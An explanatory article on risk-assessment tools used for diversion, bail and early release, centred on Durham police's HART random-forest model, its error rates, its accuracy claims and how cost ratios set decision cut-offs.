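# Risk tools that decide who gets diversion, bail or early release, and how their errors are weighted

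## What are these tools, and where do they decide who gets lighter treatment?

In criminal justice, a risk tool is a checklist, formula or machine-learning model that uses a person's record to forecast their behaviour. Most forecast a new arrest or conviction within a fixed period, or a missed court date. Police forces, courts and prison services consult them when deciding whether to give someone a warning and a course instead of a prosecution, release before trial instead of detention, probation instead of prison, or an earlier release date. "Leniency programme" here means any of these lighter options.

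The forecasts can be wrong in two ways. A cautious error, or false positive, is a forecast of worse behavior than actually follows, and it usually means that someone who would have stayed out of trouble loses the lighter treatment. A dangerous error, or false negative, is a forecast of better behavior than follows, so officials give lighter treatment to someone who goes on to offend. With the same information, a designer can make one error rarer only by accepting more of the other, so someone has to decide, openly or by default, which is worse.

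### Four points in the process

After an arrest in England and Wales, the police can deal with the case themselves instead of sending it to court, usually on conditions that the suspect accepts. This is diversion, which officials there call an out-of-court disposal or resolution. One form is deferred prosecution, in which the police hold back a charge and drop it if the person keeps to an agreed contract. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used a machine-learning model called HART (the Harm Assessment Risk Tool) to help custody officers identify candidates for these contracts.

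If the police do charge someone, a court decides where that person waits for trial. The best-known tool at this stage is the Public Safety Assessment, which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed for US courts. "Leniency" is an awkward word here, because freedom is supposed to be the starting point. The R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) points out that a court cannot punish anyone for the charged conduct before conviction, so any restriction needs a narrower purpose, such as getting the person back to court or, where the facts support it, protecting the public. An error on the side of caution at a bail hearing therefore takes away something the person already had a claim to, which is harder to say of a convicted prisoner seeking early release.

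At sentencing, risk tools help decide whether a convicted person needs to go to prison. Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment is a points worksheet for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's guidelines would otherwise recommend prison or jail. Those who score low enough are recommended for another punishment, such as probation.

The last stage where these tools are used is release from prison. US federal prisons score people with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, and the score affects how soon a prisoner can move to home confinement or a halfway house. Parole boards in several US states also use forecasts. But many releases don't depend on individual forecasts. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) counts 12,977 releases from sentences in England and Wales between January and March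 2026. Only 85 of those were from indeterminate sentences, under which a prisoner serves a minimum term and then has to ask the Parole Board for release. Another 2,426 prisoners left that quarter on home detention curfew, a scheme for spending the last part of a custodial term at home. Many others were released early under a rule, in force since 2024, that brought forward the release date for whole classes of sentence, based on the offence and the length of the term, with no personal score.

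### From a record to a decision

The Public Safety Assessment is a clear example of how these tools usually work. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and court history, including pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Each fact carries a set number of points. The totals are converted into two scores from one to six, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, with a separate flag for violence. The calculation up to this point is the same everywhere.

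Each county or state that adopts the tool then draws up its own grid, which assigns a recommendation, such as release with no conditions or release with regular check-ins, to each combination of scores. The cut-offs are the scores at which the recommendation changes. Moving a cut-off by one point changes the recommendation for some defendants, even though nothing about them or their forecast has changed. A judge sees the scores and the recommendation, then makes the decision.

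These tools forecast what officials will record, such as a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some people are arrested without having committed a crime. Choosing a cut-off is a policy decision, often made by people who did not build the score.

Some risk scores only advise officials, who can depart from them (an "override"). Others decide the matter or come close to it. PATTERN, the tool used in US federal prisons, comes close. Under the First Step Act of 2018, federal prisoners earn time credits by taking part in programmes, but they ordinarily need a PATTERN category of "minimum" or "low" to use those credits for an earlier move out of prison. Anyone in a higher category has to persuade the warden to approve a petition.

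Many schemes let a risk score settle the decision in one direction only, and that direction determines which errors get a second look. If a diversion scheme excludes everyone above a certain score but lets the officer turn down people below it, the officer can still catch a score that is too low, but a suspect whose score is too high is refused without review. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, recommends that courts use a validated tool at the earliest bail decision. It says jurisdictions can also delegate authority to pretrial or jail staff to release eligible defendants before a judge sees them, but that a score should never be the sole basis for detention. Under that design, which could use the same tool and cut-off as the diversion scheme, scores that are too high get the second look and scores that are too low may not.

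### Four rates that people confuse

Suppose 100 people want a place in a leniency programme. If free, ten of them would do serious harm and 90 would not. Officials always follow a risk tool and refuse everyone it labels high risk. This example assumes we know what all 100 would do if free, but in real life nobody knows this for the people who stay locked up.

| | Would do no harm | Would do harm | Total |
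|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, refused | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Lower label, let through | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The 18 are the cautious errors and the 4 are the dangerous ones. There are at least four ways to turn them into a percentage:

- The share of safe people refused is 18 out of 90, or 20 per cent (the false positive rate).
- The share of refused people who were safe is 18 out of 24, or 75 per cent (the false discovery rate).
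- The share of harmful people let through is 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent (the false negative rate).
- The share of people let through who do harm is 4 out of 76, or about 5 per cent (the false omission rate).

All four figures describe the same tool on the same day. A police chief can announce that 95 per cent of the people on the programme stayed out of serious trouble. A defence lawyer can reply that three quarters of the people refused would have done so too, and a victims' group that the tool missed four in ten of the people it was meant to catch. All of them are right, but each percentage is a share of a different group, so a reader who sees a single "error rate" in a press release needs to know which group it was calculated from.

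Overall accuracy is a worse guide than any of the four. The tool gets 78 people out of 100 right, while letting everybody in without a tool would get 90 right. Few people would conclude that letting everybody in is better, because a plain count of correct answers treats refusing a safe person and releasing a dangerous one as equally bad, and few people think they are. Designers can instead state how much worse one error is than the other, which they call a cost ratio.

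### Why most high-risk labels are wrong

A bad tool would produce the surprising 75 per cent figure, but so would a fairly good one if the outcome it forecasts is rare. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome. In the table the base rate is 10 per cent, so there are nine safe people for every harmful one. Even a modest error rate among the 90 safe people in every 100 produces more mistaken labels than there are harmful people.

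The general relation is short enough to write down. Call the base rate b, the share of safe people refused f, and the share of harmful people refused h. Then

share of refused people who were safe = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + hb].

In the table, f is 0.2 and h is 0.6. If both stay fixed, the share of refusals that are mistaken depends on the base rate. It is 25 per cent when half the group would do harm, 75 per cent when 10 per cent would, and 94 per cent when 2 per cent would, even though the tool tells the two sorts of people apart equally well in each case. Setting the formula equal to one half gives b = f/(f + h), which here is 25 per cent. Below that base rate, most of this tool's high-risk labels are wrong.

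The tool would have to be much more accurate before most of its refusals were correct. At a base rate of 10 per cent, a tool that catches six of the ten harmful people would have to wrongly refuse fewer than six of the 90 safe ones, which means cutting f from 20 per cent to under 7 per cent. The choice of outcome also matters a great deal, because it sets the base rate. Being arrested again for any offence within two or three years is common among people with long records, so a label that forecasts it may well be right more often than not. Serious violence, the outcome the public fears most, is much rarer.

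Calling these labels "wrong" is open to a fair objection. A high-risk label usually means that a person belongs to a group with a higher rate of offending, not that this person will offend. The tool in the table does identify such a group, since a quarter of the people refused would do harm, against about one in twenty of the rest, nearly five times the rate. The labels can therefore be right about the group and still wrong about the 18. But because a cut-off turns the forecast into a yes or a no, each of those 18 people loses the whole benefit, however reasonable the odds were for the group.

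### How much diversion and release there is

In England and Wales diversion is growing again. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice System Statistics Quarterly* (2026) gives 226,600 out-of-court resolutions for the year to March 2026, up 5 per cent. They made up 14 per cent of the 1.59 million individuals the system formally dealt with, a total that includes companies and counts a person again each time. The total also includes 809,000 prosecutions for minor motoring offences, and without those the share is roughly 29 per cent. Most of the out-of-court resolutions, 185,600, were community resolutions, which are informal settlements in which the offender might apologise, pay for damage or attend a course. That is the highest number of community resolutions on record, but the total for all types is well below the 377,934 that the Ministry of Justice's *Individuals entering the criminal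 justice system* (2026) shows for 2012.

The ministry's count covers cautions, community resolutions, penalty notices and cannabis or khat warnings, so it misses some diversion. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) also lists cases where police arrange a diversionary, educational or other intervention and then take no further action. Children's cases are only now getting their own statistical series, and the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *New Youth Justice Diversion Statistics* (2026) reports about 13,500 diversionary outcomes involving youth justice services. None of these sources records whether an officer looked at a risk score first, so they show how many decisions a tool could influence but not how many it does.

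For release before trial, the clearest figure for England and Wales comes from the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases. In the year to March 2026 it held 54 per cent of defendants in custody and bailed 45 per cent, according to the Ministry of Justice. Magistrates' courts, where nearly all cases start, sent 67,000 people to custody. That was only 5 per cent of defendants, but 80 per cent had no remand decision to make or no record of one, and without them the share is nearer a quarter. Of the people held at the Crown Court, 79 per cent later received an immediate or suspended prison sentence, against 51 per cent of those on bail. The other 21 per cent should not be counted as errors of caution, because a sentence reflects the offence, whereas the grounds for holding someone include the risk that they will abscond or offend in the meantime.

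On 30 June 2026, prisons in England and Wales held 15,386 people on remand, 18 per cent of all prisoners, and 10,242 of them were awaiting trial. The remand total was 13 per cent lower than a year before. The Ministry of Justice attributes the fall mainly to courts handling cases faster, so it isn't evidence that anyone has become more willing to release people.

The American numbers are larger and less informative. According to *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026), a US Bureau of Justice Statistics report, local jails held 450,700 unconvicted people at midyear 2024. They made up 68 per cent of everyone in jail, up from 59 per cent in 2014, and some were there for reasons other than a pending charge. A one-day count also misses most admissions, since jails recorded 7.9 million over the year and the average stay was 31 days. The report counts people in custody, so it gives no total for defendants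 released before trial. There is also no regular federal count of diversion, which prosecutors and courts mostly run county by county.

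## How did Durham's custody tool sort suspects, and which errors did it make?

The evidence on Durham is far better than the national statistics because the force tested HART on a full year of arrests and Sheena Urwin, its head of criminal justice, wrote up the results. Her thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016), describes the model's design and gives every cell of its error table. It is not an independent audit, since Urwin worked for the force and her supervisor, the Cambridge criminologist Geoffrey Barnes, had built the model. But it is candid, and its tables are detailed enough to check most of the claims since made for and against HART.

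### From an arrest to a label

Barnes and the force built HART from about 104,000 custody events in Durham between 2008 and 2012. A custody event is one arrest plus the decision that ends the first spell in custody, so a person with five arrests appears five times. Each event fell into one of three classes, based on the force's records of what the person did in the next two years. "High" meant a new serious offence, such as murder, attempted murder, grievous bodily harm, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence. "Moderate" meant only less serious new offences, and "low" meant no new offence.

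A "moderate" label means the model forecasts that the person will offend again within two years, but only in a minor way. The word is a little misleading because it suggests a middling chance of something bad. Moderate was also the most common outcome, at 48.5 per cent of the events used to build the model, while 40.3 per cent were low and 11.2 per cent were high.

HART uses 34 facts about a suspect. Twenty-six describe the person's history with Durham police: how old they were at their first offence of various kinds, how many earlier offences of each kind they had, how long ago the last one was, and how often they had been in custody. If someone has no history of weapon offences, for example, the model enters 100 years since the last one. Three more facts describe the current arrest. The rest are age, gender, two measures of where the person lives, and the number of intelligence reports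 that the police hold on them. An unfounded rumour adds as much to that number as a solid tip.

HART is a "random forest" made up of 509 decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of questions about the predictors (is the suspect under 25? does the suspect have more than three earlier violent offences?) that ends in one of the three labels. Barnes grew each tree from a different random selection of cases and predictors, so they don't all make the same mistakes. Each tree casts one vote on a new suspect, and the label with the most votes becomes the forecast, even without a majority. One suspect in the test year got 198 votes for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, and so was labelled low.

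In their review *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes (2018) wrote that the forest had over 4.2 million decision points. They thought the force could publish them, but that outsiders would need a huge amount of time and effort to understand them.

The tool's groups look much as an experienced custody sergeant might expect. In Urwin's test year, the average person with a low forecast was 34, with fewer than one earlier offence on the force's system and between one and two intelligence reports. The moderate group averaged 30 years old, 20 earlier offences and 47 reports, and the high group 25 years old, 32 offences and 71 reports. Urwin found this reassuring. The averages also mean that most people in the low group were nearly new to the police.

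### The rule for getting into Checkpoint

The people involved did not always describe HART's purpose in the same way. In a University of Cambridge feature, Barnes gave the example of an officer at 3am who must decide whether to release a man on bail or hold him until Monday. Most early press coverage described the tool similarly. But according to the UK Parliament transcript, Urwin told MPs in December 2017 that bail and custody were not the point, and that the force wanted help choosing people for rehabilitation.

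That choice was about Checkpoint, the force's deferred prosecution scheme. Durham Constabulary's *Application for Goldstein Award*, an entry for a policing prize, lists nine conditions:

- The suspect lives in County Durham or Darlington.
- The offence took place there.
- The suspect is over 18.
- A magistrates' court could try the offence.
- The suspect is not on bail or under a court order.
- The suspect has admitted the offence, or the police have enough evidence to charge.
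- The offence is no more than three months old.
- HART's forecast is moderate.
- The offence is on an agreed list.

The list is fairly generous. It includes shoplifting, drug possession, criminal damage and common assault, but also assault causing actual bodily harm, carrying a blade and, at the force's discretion, burglary of a home. It omits robbery, grievous bodily harm and sexual offences.

Eligible suspects who agreed to take part met a "navigator", usually within one to three days. Navigators were specialist workers, about a third of them former offenders recovering from drug misuse. The suspect and navigator drew up a four-month contract with up to five conditions. Two were compulsory: not to reoffend, and to take part in some form of restorative justice if the victim wanted it. The others could be sessions with services for problems such as drink, debt or housing, and 18 to 36 hours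 of voluntary work, a GPS tag, or both. Four months left the force enough time to prosecute within the six-month deadline if the person broke the contract. Anyone who completed it avoided a conviction. In the force's own trial, which ran from 2016 to 2018 and gave eligible suspects places at random, the Checkpoint group reoffended less than the comparison group.

A suspect could fail the HART condition because their forecast risk was either too low or too high. The Law Gazette explained that there was no point in offering the programme to people who were not going to reoffend anyway, and that a second chance for someone who went on to rape or murder would be a disaster. Excluding low-risk suspects makes sense for a force with a limited number of navigators, because intensive help for people who don't need it takes up the navigators' time. But it could feel perverse to the suspect. If two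 people were arrested for the same shoplifting, the one with a clean record might be forecast as low risk and go through the ordinary process, which could end in a caution or conviction, while the one with 20 earlier offences could be offered the programme and leave with nothing new on their record.

The force may have seen the problem, because it later opened a second route for first-time offenders and for people who came to a police interview voluntarily. By March 2019, 530 people had entered through the original route, 686 through the second and 451 through a third, for domestic abuse. Durham Constabulary describes the forecast only as the way into the trial, so it isn't clear how many of the 1,137 people on the other two routes needed a forecast.

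Urwin, Barnes and the force always described HART as advisory, and officers could ignore it when deciding whether to charge or bail someone. But the wrong label was enough to keep a person out of Checkpoint.

### What happened to the 2013 forecasts

Urwin tested the model on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which had been used to build it. She compared what HART would have forecast for each event with the force's records for the following two years. HART was not yet in use, so the forecasts did not affect what happened to anyone. The thesis gives the results as percentages of all events, with counts for three of the cells, and the remaining counts can be calculated.

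| HART's forecast | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 931 (6.26%) | 1,489 (10.01%) | 332 (2.23%) | 2,752 (18.49%) |
| Moderate | 726 (4.88%) | 4,841 (32.53%) | 2,016 (13.55%) | 7,583 (50.95%) |
| Low | 108 (0.73%) | 865 (5.81%) | 3,574 (24.02%) | 4,547 (30.55%) |
| Total | 1,765 (11.86%) | 7,195 (48.35%) | 5,922 (39.79%) | 14,882 |

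The forecast was right for 9,346 events, or 62.8 per cent, which is the total of the three cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Forecasting moderate risk for everyone would have been right 48.35 per cent of the time.

The first column includes the errors that the force most feared, where HART failed to forecast a serious offence. Serious offences followed 1,765 of the events. HART had forecast 931 of these as high risk, 726 as moderate and 108 as low, so it caught a little over half. The 834 it missed are the dangerous errors, if the test is whether HART forecast a serious offence.

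The top row covers the people HART would have kept out of Checkpoint as too dangerous. Of 2,752 high forecasts, 931 (33.8 per cent) were followed by a serious offence. The other 1,821, about two thirds, were cautious errors. In 1,489 of these the person committed only lesser offences, and in 332 the person committed none. There were a little over two cautious errors for every dangerous error.

The high label was still informative. A serious offence followed 34 per cent of high forecasts, 10 per cent of moderate ones and 2 per cent of low ones. Most high labels were wrong because serious offending was rare, following only 12 per cent of arrests. HART gave the high label to 53 per cent of the people who went on to commit a serious offence and to 14 per cent of those who did not. At those rates, most high labels would be right only if serious offending followed more than about 21 per cent of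 arrests.

Checkpoint was meant for people who would otherwise go on committing lesser offences, and the table includes 7,195 events of that kind. HART's forecasts would have excluded 2,354 of them, about a third, by rating the risk too high in 1,489 and too low in 865. HART also gave 2,016 moderate forecasts to people who did not offend again, and the scheme did not intend to assign its navigators to them.

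A moderate HART forecast was only one of nine conditions for entering Checkpoint. The 2013 events include children, people under court orders and people whose offence did not qualify, so only some of the 726 serious offenders with moderate forecasts could have entered. The model used only data from Durham's own systems. Someone with a violent record in another force's area could appear to have no record, and a robbery in Newcastle after release would not be counted among the outcomes. The counts can also overstate offending, because an "offence" here can be an arrest on which the police took no further action. One of the 108 was such an arrest, for rape.

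### The 98 per cent and the 88 per cent

In the Cambridge feature, Barnes described HART as "98% accurate at avoiding this most dangerous form of error", in which the tool rates someone relatively safe who then commits a serious violent offence. Urwin's thesis likewise concludes that the force can be 98 per cent sure that the worst case will not happen. Oswald and Urwin, in *Written evidence*, told MPs in April 2017 that the designers had deliberately made the model overestimate risk to keep such errors down.

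The calculation is correct. A serious offence followed 108 of the 4,547 low forecasts, or 2.4 per cent, so about 98 per cent were not followed by one. But 88 per cent of all arrests in 2013 were not followed by a serious offence either, so a sergeant who called every suspect safe would have been right that often. HART still offered a real gain, because the chance of a serious offence was just over 2 per cent after a low forecast, compared with about 12 per cent across all arrests.

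The bigger problem is that the 98 per cent figure covers suspects with a low forecast, who could not enter Checkpoint and so did not get the leniency that HART was meant to ration. Checkpoint was open to suspects with moderate forecasts, and a serious offence followed 726 of those 7,583 forecasts, or 9.6 per cent. Counted the same way as the 98 per cent, the figure for this group would have been 90 per cent, only slightly better than the 88 per cent for suspects in general. The list of permitted offences and the other conditions probably reduced the risk further, but the forecast alone did little to keep serious offenders out.

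The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* (2017) reported that low-risk forecasts were accurate 98 per cent of the time and high-risk forecasts 88 per cent. On HART's own definition, high-risk forecasts were wrong two times in three, not about one time in eight as the 88 per cent figure suggests.

The BBC did not explain where the 88 per cent figure came from, but the source is probably the thesis, which shows that 12.06 per cent of people with a high forecast committed no offence in the next two years. The remaining 87.94 per cent did offend. If this is the source, the figure counts a high forecast as accurate when the person committed any new offence, even a minor theft, although "high" was supposed to mean a serious one.

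The two figures therefore use different tests, each the more favourable one for its label. A low forecast counts as correct if the person committed no serious offence, even if they shoplifted, while a high forecast counts as correct if the person committed any offence, including shoplifting. By the HART designers' own definitions of the labels, low forecasts were right 78.6 per cent of the time and high forecasts 33.8 per cent.

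### How quickly the accuracy fell

Barnes could estimate the forest's accuracy without waiting for new cases, because each tree was built without some of the 2008 to 2012 events and could be tested on those. This estimate is decent but usually too high, since the left-out events come from the same years and conditions as the rest. The first proper test used the 2013 events.

| | Estimate from 2008–2012 | Result for 2013 |
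|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were right | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Serious offenders with a high forecast | 72.6% | 52.7% |
| Serious offenders with a moderate forecast | 20.1% | 41.1% |
| High forecasts followed by a serious offence | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| Low forecasts followed by a serious offence | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The drop in overall accuracy is not unusual. Urwin compares it with an earlier random forest for US probationers, which Barnes had worked on and which lost 8.3 points in a similar test. The fall from 72.6 to 52.7 per cent is more serious, because the main purpose of a high forecast was to find serious offenders. Urwin calls this drop large and undesirable and accepts that many people may find it unacceptable.

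Nearly all the additional serious offenders whom HART missed in the second test were forecast as moderate risk. Serious offenders with a moderate forecast more than doubled as a share of all events, from 2.25 to 4.88 per cent. (Urwin puts the increase at 54 per cent, but that divides by the later figure instead of the earlier one.) The share of low forecasts that ended in a serious offence hardly changed, so the 98 per cent figure held. A force that watched only that figure would have seen no deterioration, even though risk was rising in the moderate group, which it meant to admit.

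Urwin's explanation is that the model was applying old patterns to new behaviour in 2013, when recorded violence in Durham was rising and recorded sexual offences were rising steeply. That may well be part of it, but the share of arrests followed by a serious offence rose only from 11.2 to 11.9 per cent, which seems too little to account for a 20-point fall in the share of those cases that HART caught. The pattern of offending may have changed more than its amount did, or the original estimate may have been too optimistic.

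The model's share of high forecasts rose from 16.7 to 18.5 per cent because more of the people arrested in 2013 had the kind of record that led to one. Her other reading, that the model responded to the harder conditions by becoming more cautious, is less convincing because its 509 trees were the same in both tests. Most of the extra high forecasts were wrong, since the number of correct ones fell.

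HART's accuracy seems to have kept falling. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported that HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time for people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017, narrowly ahead of the custody officers' own forecasts. The campaign group Fair Trials, in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, called this no better than flipping a coin. That comparison is unfair, because a coin has two sides and HART chose between three labels. A better baseline is to call everyone moderate, which would have been right 48 per cent of the time in 2013. If the mix of outcomes was similar in the later period, HART beat that baseline by about six points, which is not much for a model with 4.2 million decision points.

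### Postcodes and bought profiles

HART's two predictors based on where a suspect lived drew more public criticism than its error rates did. One was the first half of the suspect's postcode, with a separate value for each of the most common postcode areas in County Durham. The other was a code from Mosaic, a product that sorts households and neighbourhoods into types, which the data company Experian sells mainly to marketers.

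The campaign group Big Brother Watch discovered that Durham police had paid Experian for Mosaic data. Techdirt's *UK Police Use Zipcode Profiles, Garden Size And First Names* reported the group's findings, including that Mosaic has 66 categories, with names such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage". Fair Trials later quoted some of the category descriptions. One described "Crowded Kaleidoscope" as "multi-cultural" families in cramped flats and linked it to the names Abdi and Asha. Another described "Low Income Workers" as heavy television viewers with few qualifications.

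The developers told Parliament, in a submission quoted by the BBC, that living in a given postcode "has no direct impact on the result", because the trees combine it with all the other predictors in thousands of ways. This fairly describes how a random forest works, and no suspect got a high forecast for an address alone. But it doesn't show that the address made no difference, and there would have been no reason to include it if it never changed a forecast. Urwin found a strong association between the postcode areas and the forecasts, but this doesn't show how much the postcode itself contributed, because people with long records may live in some areas more than others.

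The developers shared a worry about feedback. If the police respond to high forecasts by spending more time in certain postcodes, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests will go into the data for the next version of the model. By early 2018 the force was rebuilding HART with newer data and planned to drop the postcode area, according to WIRED UK's *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*. This would have left in the other place predictor, the Mosaic code.

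### How many people, and why it ended

Durham police used HART to assess 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, in 22,265 assessments, according to figures Fair Trials obtained through a freedom of information request. The figures by risk level are 12,262 moderate, 7,111 low and 3,292 high, which add up to 22,665, or 400 more than the stated total. Someone probably mistyped a digit, but the published figures don't show which number is wrong. Fair Trials also writes of 3,292 "people" at high risk, but these must be assessments, since some people had several.

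Nobody has published what happened after each of these assessments. If the error rates from 2013 had held, about 2,200 of the 3,292 high forecasts would have been for people who did not commit a serious offence in the next two years, and about 1,200 of the moderate forecasts would have been for people who did. HART's accuracy was falling, so the true numbers may well be worse.

Thompson says the force stopped using the tool in September 2020, after the research project had finished, while Fair Trials says it was in use until 2021. Both say the force stopped because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal standards. Fair Trials found this ironic, because police forces usually justify such tools as a way to save time and money.

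The force's reason is believable, though. Barnes had warned from the start that such a model needs frequent rebuilding with recent data, and the share of serious offenders that HART caught had dropped by 20 percentage points in the first year after the data it was built on. To keep it accurate, the force would have had to repeat much of the original work every year or two, for a scheme that by 2019 was taking most of its participants through other routes. Fair Trials, which wants such tools banned, asked Durham how many people it had charged and prosecuted after a HART forecast. The force had not released the number when Fair Trials published its figures.

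## How is one error made to count for more than the other?

Barnes and Durham police wanted HART to overestimate risk, which meant deciding by how much. The cost ratio, written k here, sets that amount and rarely has anything to do with money. A police chief who thinks missing one future robber is as bad as refusing diversion to ten harmless people has chosen a k of 10.

### From a cost ratio to a cut-off

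Take someone who will do serious harm with probability p if officials grant leniency. Score a cautious error as 1 and a dangerous error as k. Granting leniency has an average cost of pk, because the dangerous error happens with probability p. Refusing has an average cost of 1 − p, the chance that the person would have been safe. Leniency is the better choice when

pk < 1 − p, which rearranges to p < 1/(1 + k).

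If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 per cent. It falls to 33 per cent when k is 2 and to 9 per cent when k is 10. The formula also works when a false alarm is the worse error. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) provisionally treats a false alarm as twice as bad as a missed absence, so k is one half and the cut-off is 67 per cent.

The cut-off is easy to get slightly wrong. An example in the documentation for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, treats a missed bad loan as five times as bad as a wrongly refused good one, and puts the cut-off at one in five. The correct cut-off is one in six, because one to five is the odds, not the probability. In a leniency programme, the same mistake would admit everyone with a risk between 17 and 20 per cent, whom the designers meant to refuse.

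A risk tool built without choosing k still weights the two errors. Standard logistic regression software, long the usual way to build these tools, treats both errors as equally costly unless someone intervenes. *Forecasting Murder* (Berk, Sherman, Barnes and colleagues, 2009) applied this method to 30,000 people on probation or parole in Philadelphia, 322 of whom were later charged with murder or attempted murder. The regression flagged two people, one of them wrongly. With equal costs, it flags only people whose estimated risk reaches 50 per cent, and hardly anyone's does when the outcome is that rare. Berk and Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, warn that when officials don't set a cost ratio, the algorithm in effect applies one anyway, and it may defy common sense.

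The formula also assumes that refusing leniency prevents the harm. Detention mostly does so while it lasts, but prosecuting a shoplifter instead of diverting them may prevent very little. If refusal prevents only a share s of the harm, the cut-off becomes 1/(1 + sk). When k is 10 and s is one fifth, the cut-off rises from 9 to 33 per cent. For a scheme like Checkpoint, s could matter as much as k, and s is harder to estimate.

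### A thousand people in five bands

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a leniency programme and an accurate tool sorts them into five risk bands. The tool is accurate in the sense that 5 per cent of the people in the 5 per cent band would do harm, and likewise for the higher bands. The table includes half people because its figures are averages.

| Risk | People | Would do harm | Would do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
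| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| 10% | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 35% | 150 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 192.5 | 807.5 |

When k is 10, the cut-off is 9 per cent and only the 5 per cent band gets leniency. This produces 15 dangerous errors and about 522 cautious ones, who are the safe people in the other four bands. When k is 2, the cut-off is 33 per cent, so the 10 and 20 per cent bands also get leniency. Dangerous errors rise to 80 and cautious ones fall to about 137.

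| Cost ratio | Cut-off | People given leniency | Dangerous errors | Cautious errors | Cautious errors per dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 900 | 132.5 | 40 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 33% | 750 | 80 | 137.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 17% | 550 | 40 | 297.5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 9% | 300 | 15 | 522.5 | 35 |

The last column shows the realised error ratio, which does not equal the cost ratio in any row. A designer who sets the cost ratio at 10 gets a realised ratio of 35. Each row is still the policy with the lowest weighted error total for its cost ratio, so the mismatch is not a mistake. When k is 10, admitting only the 5 per cent band gives a total of 10 × 15 + 522.5 = 672.5, compared with 697.5 for admitting the 10 per cent band as well and 807.5 for refusing everybody.

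### Why the counts don't match the costs

If eleven people all sit on the 9 per cent cut-off, on average one would do harm and ten would not. Refusing all eleven prevents one dangerous error and causes ten cautious ones, which is break-even for someone with a k of 10. Refusing riskier people prevents more dangerous errors for each cautious one, so officials refuse them too.

The cost ratio therefore sets the maximum number of cautious errors that a designer will accept for each dangerous error prevented. The realised error ratio compares the cautious errors with the dangerous errors that still happened. In the example, refusing 700 people prevents 177.5 dangerous errors and causes 522.5 cautious ones. That is about three cautious errors for each dangerous error prevented, well within the limit of ten. Dividing the same 522.5 by the 15 dangerous errors that remained gives the figure of 35.

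The same cost ratio can produce almost any ratio of cautious to dangerous errors, depending on who applies. With k still at 10, if all 1,000 applicants have a risk of 5 per cent, everyone gets in, and there are 50 dangerous errors and no cautious ones. If they all have a risk of 20 per cent, nobody gets in, and there are 800 cautious errors and no dangerous ones. If 900 have a risk of 1 per cent and 100 have a risk of 60 per cent, there are 40 cautious errors and 9 dangerous ones, or 4.4 cautious errors for each dangerous one.

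The ratio of errors also shifts in real data, though less. Berk and Kuchibhotla trained a tool to forecast violent arrests after a first court hearing, treating a dangerous error as eight times as bad as a cautious one. They trained it only on White defendants. When tested on other White defendants, it made 11,246 cautious errors and 1,527 dangerous ones, a ratio of 7.4. On Black defendants, it made 34,206 cautious errors and 4,137 dangerous ones, a ratio of 8.3. The weighting was the same for both groups, but their records differed.

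Inferring a cost ratio from the error counts is therefore risky, but researchers do it. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) reports 4.2 false positives per false negative for Black offenders and 3.1 false negatives per false positive for White offenders, and infers that the algorithm gave more weight to a different error in each group. That may be true, since the researchers tuned a separate random forest for each group, but the counts alone can't establish it.

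### Two places to put the weight

The simplest way to apply a cost ratio is to build a tool that estimates each person's probability of doing harm, then set the cut-off at 1/(1 + k). In *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), a letter replying to the Philadelphia study, Paul Seed points out that this works with any method that produces a probability, including ordinary logistic regression. If Seed is right, Urwin is wrong to write that only random forests can weigh errors differently.

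Moving the cut-off keeps the cost ratio visible as a single number, which officials can change without rebuilding the model. But the tool's probabilities have to be accurate. If a tool scores people at 12 per cent when their real risk is 8 per cent, a 9 per cent cut-off will exclude people whom the designers meant to admit.

The other way is to build the weighting into the model's training. Each tree in a random forest learns from a random draw of past cases, and the designer can set up that draw so that serious offenders appear more often than they do in reality. At the end of each chain of questions, the tree gives the label shared by most of the drawn cases that reach that point.

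Suppose that one in eleven of the real people who reach a particular end point did serious harm. If the draw picks serious offenders at ten times the rate of everyone else, the two kinds appear there in equal numbers and the label could go either way. In general, a real risk of p turns into

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

in the weighted draw, which passes one half exactly when p passes 1/(1 + k). On paper, then, the two methods lead to the same decisions. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a general result of this kind, but he also argued that rebalancing the training cases changes decision-tree methods very little in practice. A designer who enters ten may not get ten out.

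Weighting the draw also distorts the scores. With k at 10, a real risk of 5 per cent looks like 34 per cent in the weighted draw, and a real risk of 20 per cent looks like 71 per cent. An official shown those figures would badly overestimate the person's risk. Berk and Kuchibhotla note that a random forest's votes are not probabilities in the first place, so the Durham suspect who got 115 of HART's 509 votes for high risk did not necessarily have a 23 per cent chance of committing a serious offence.

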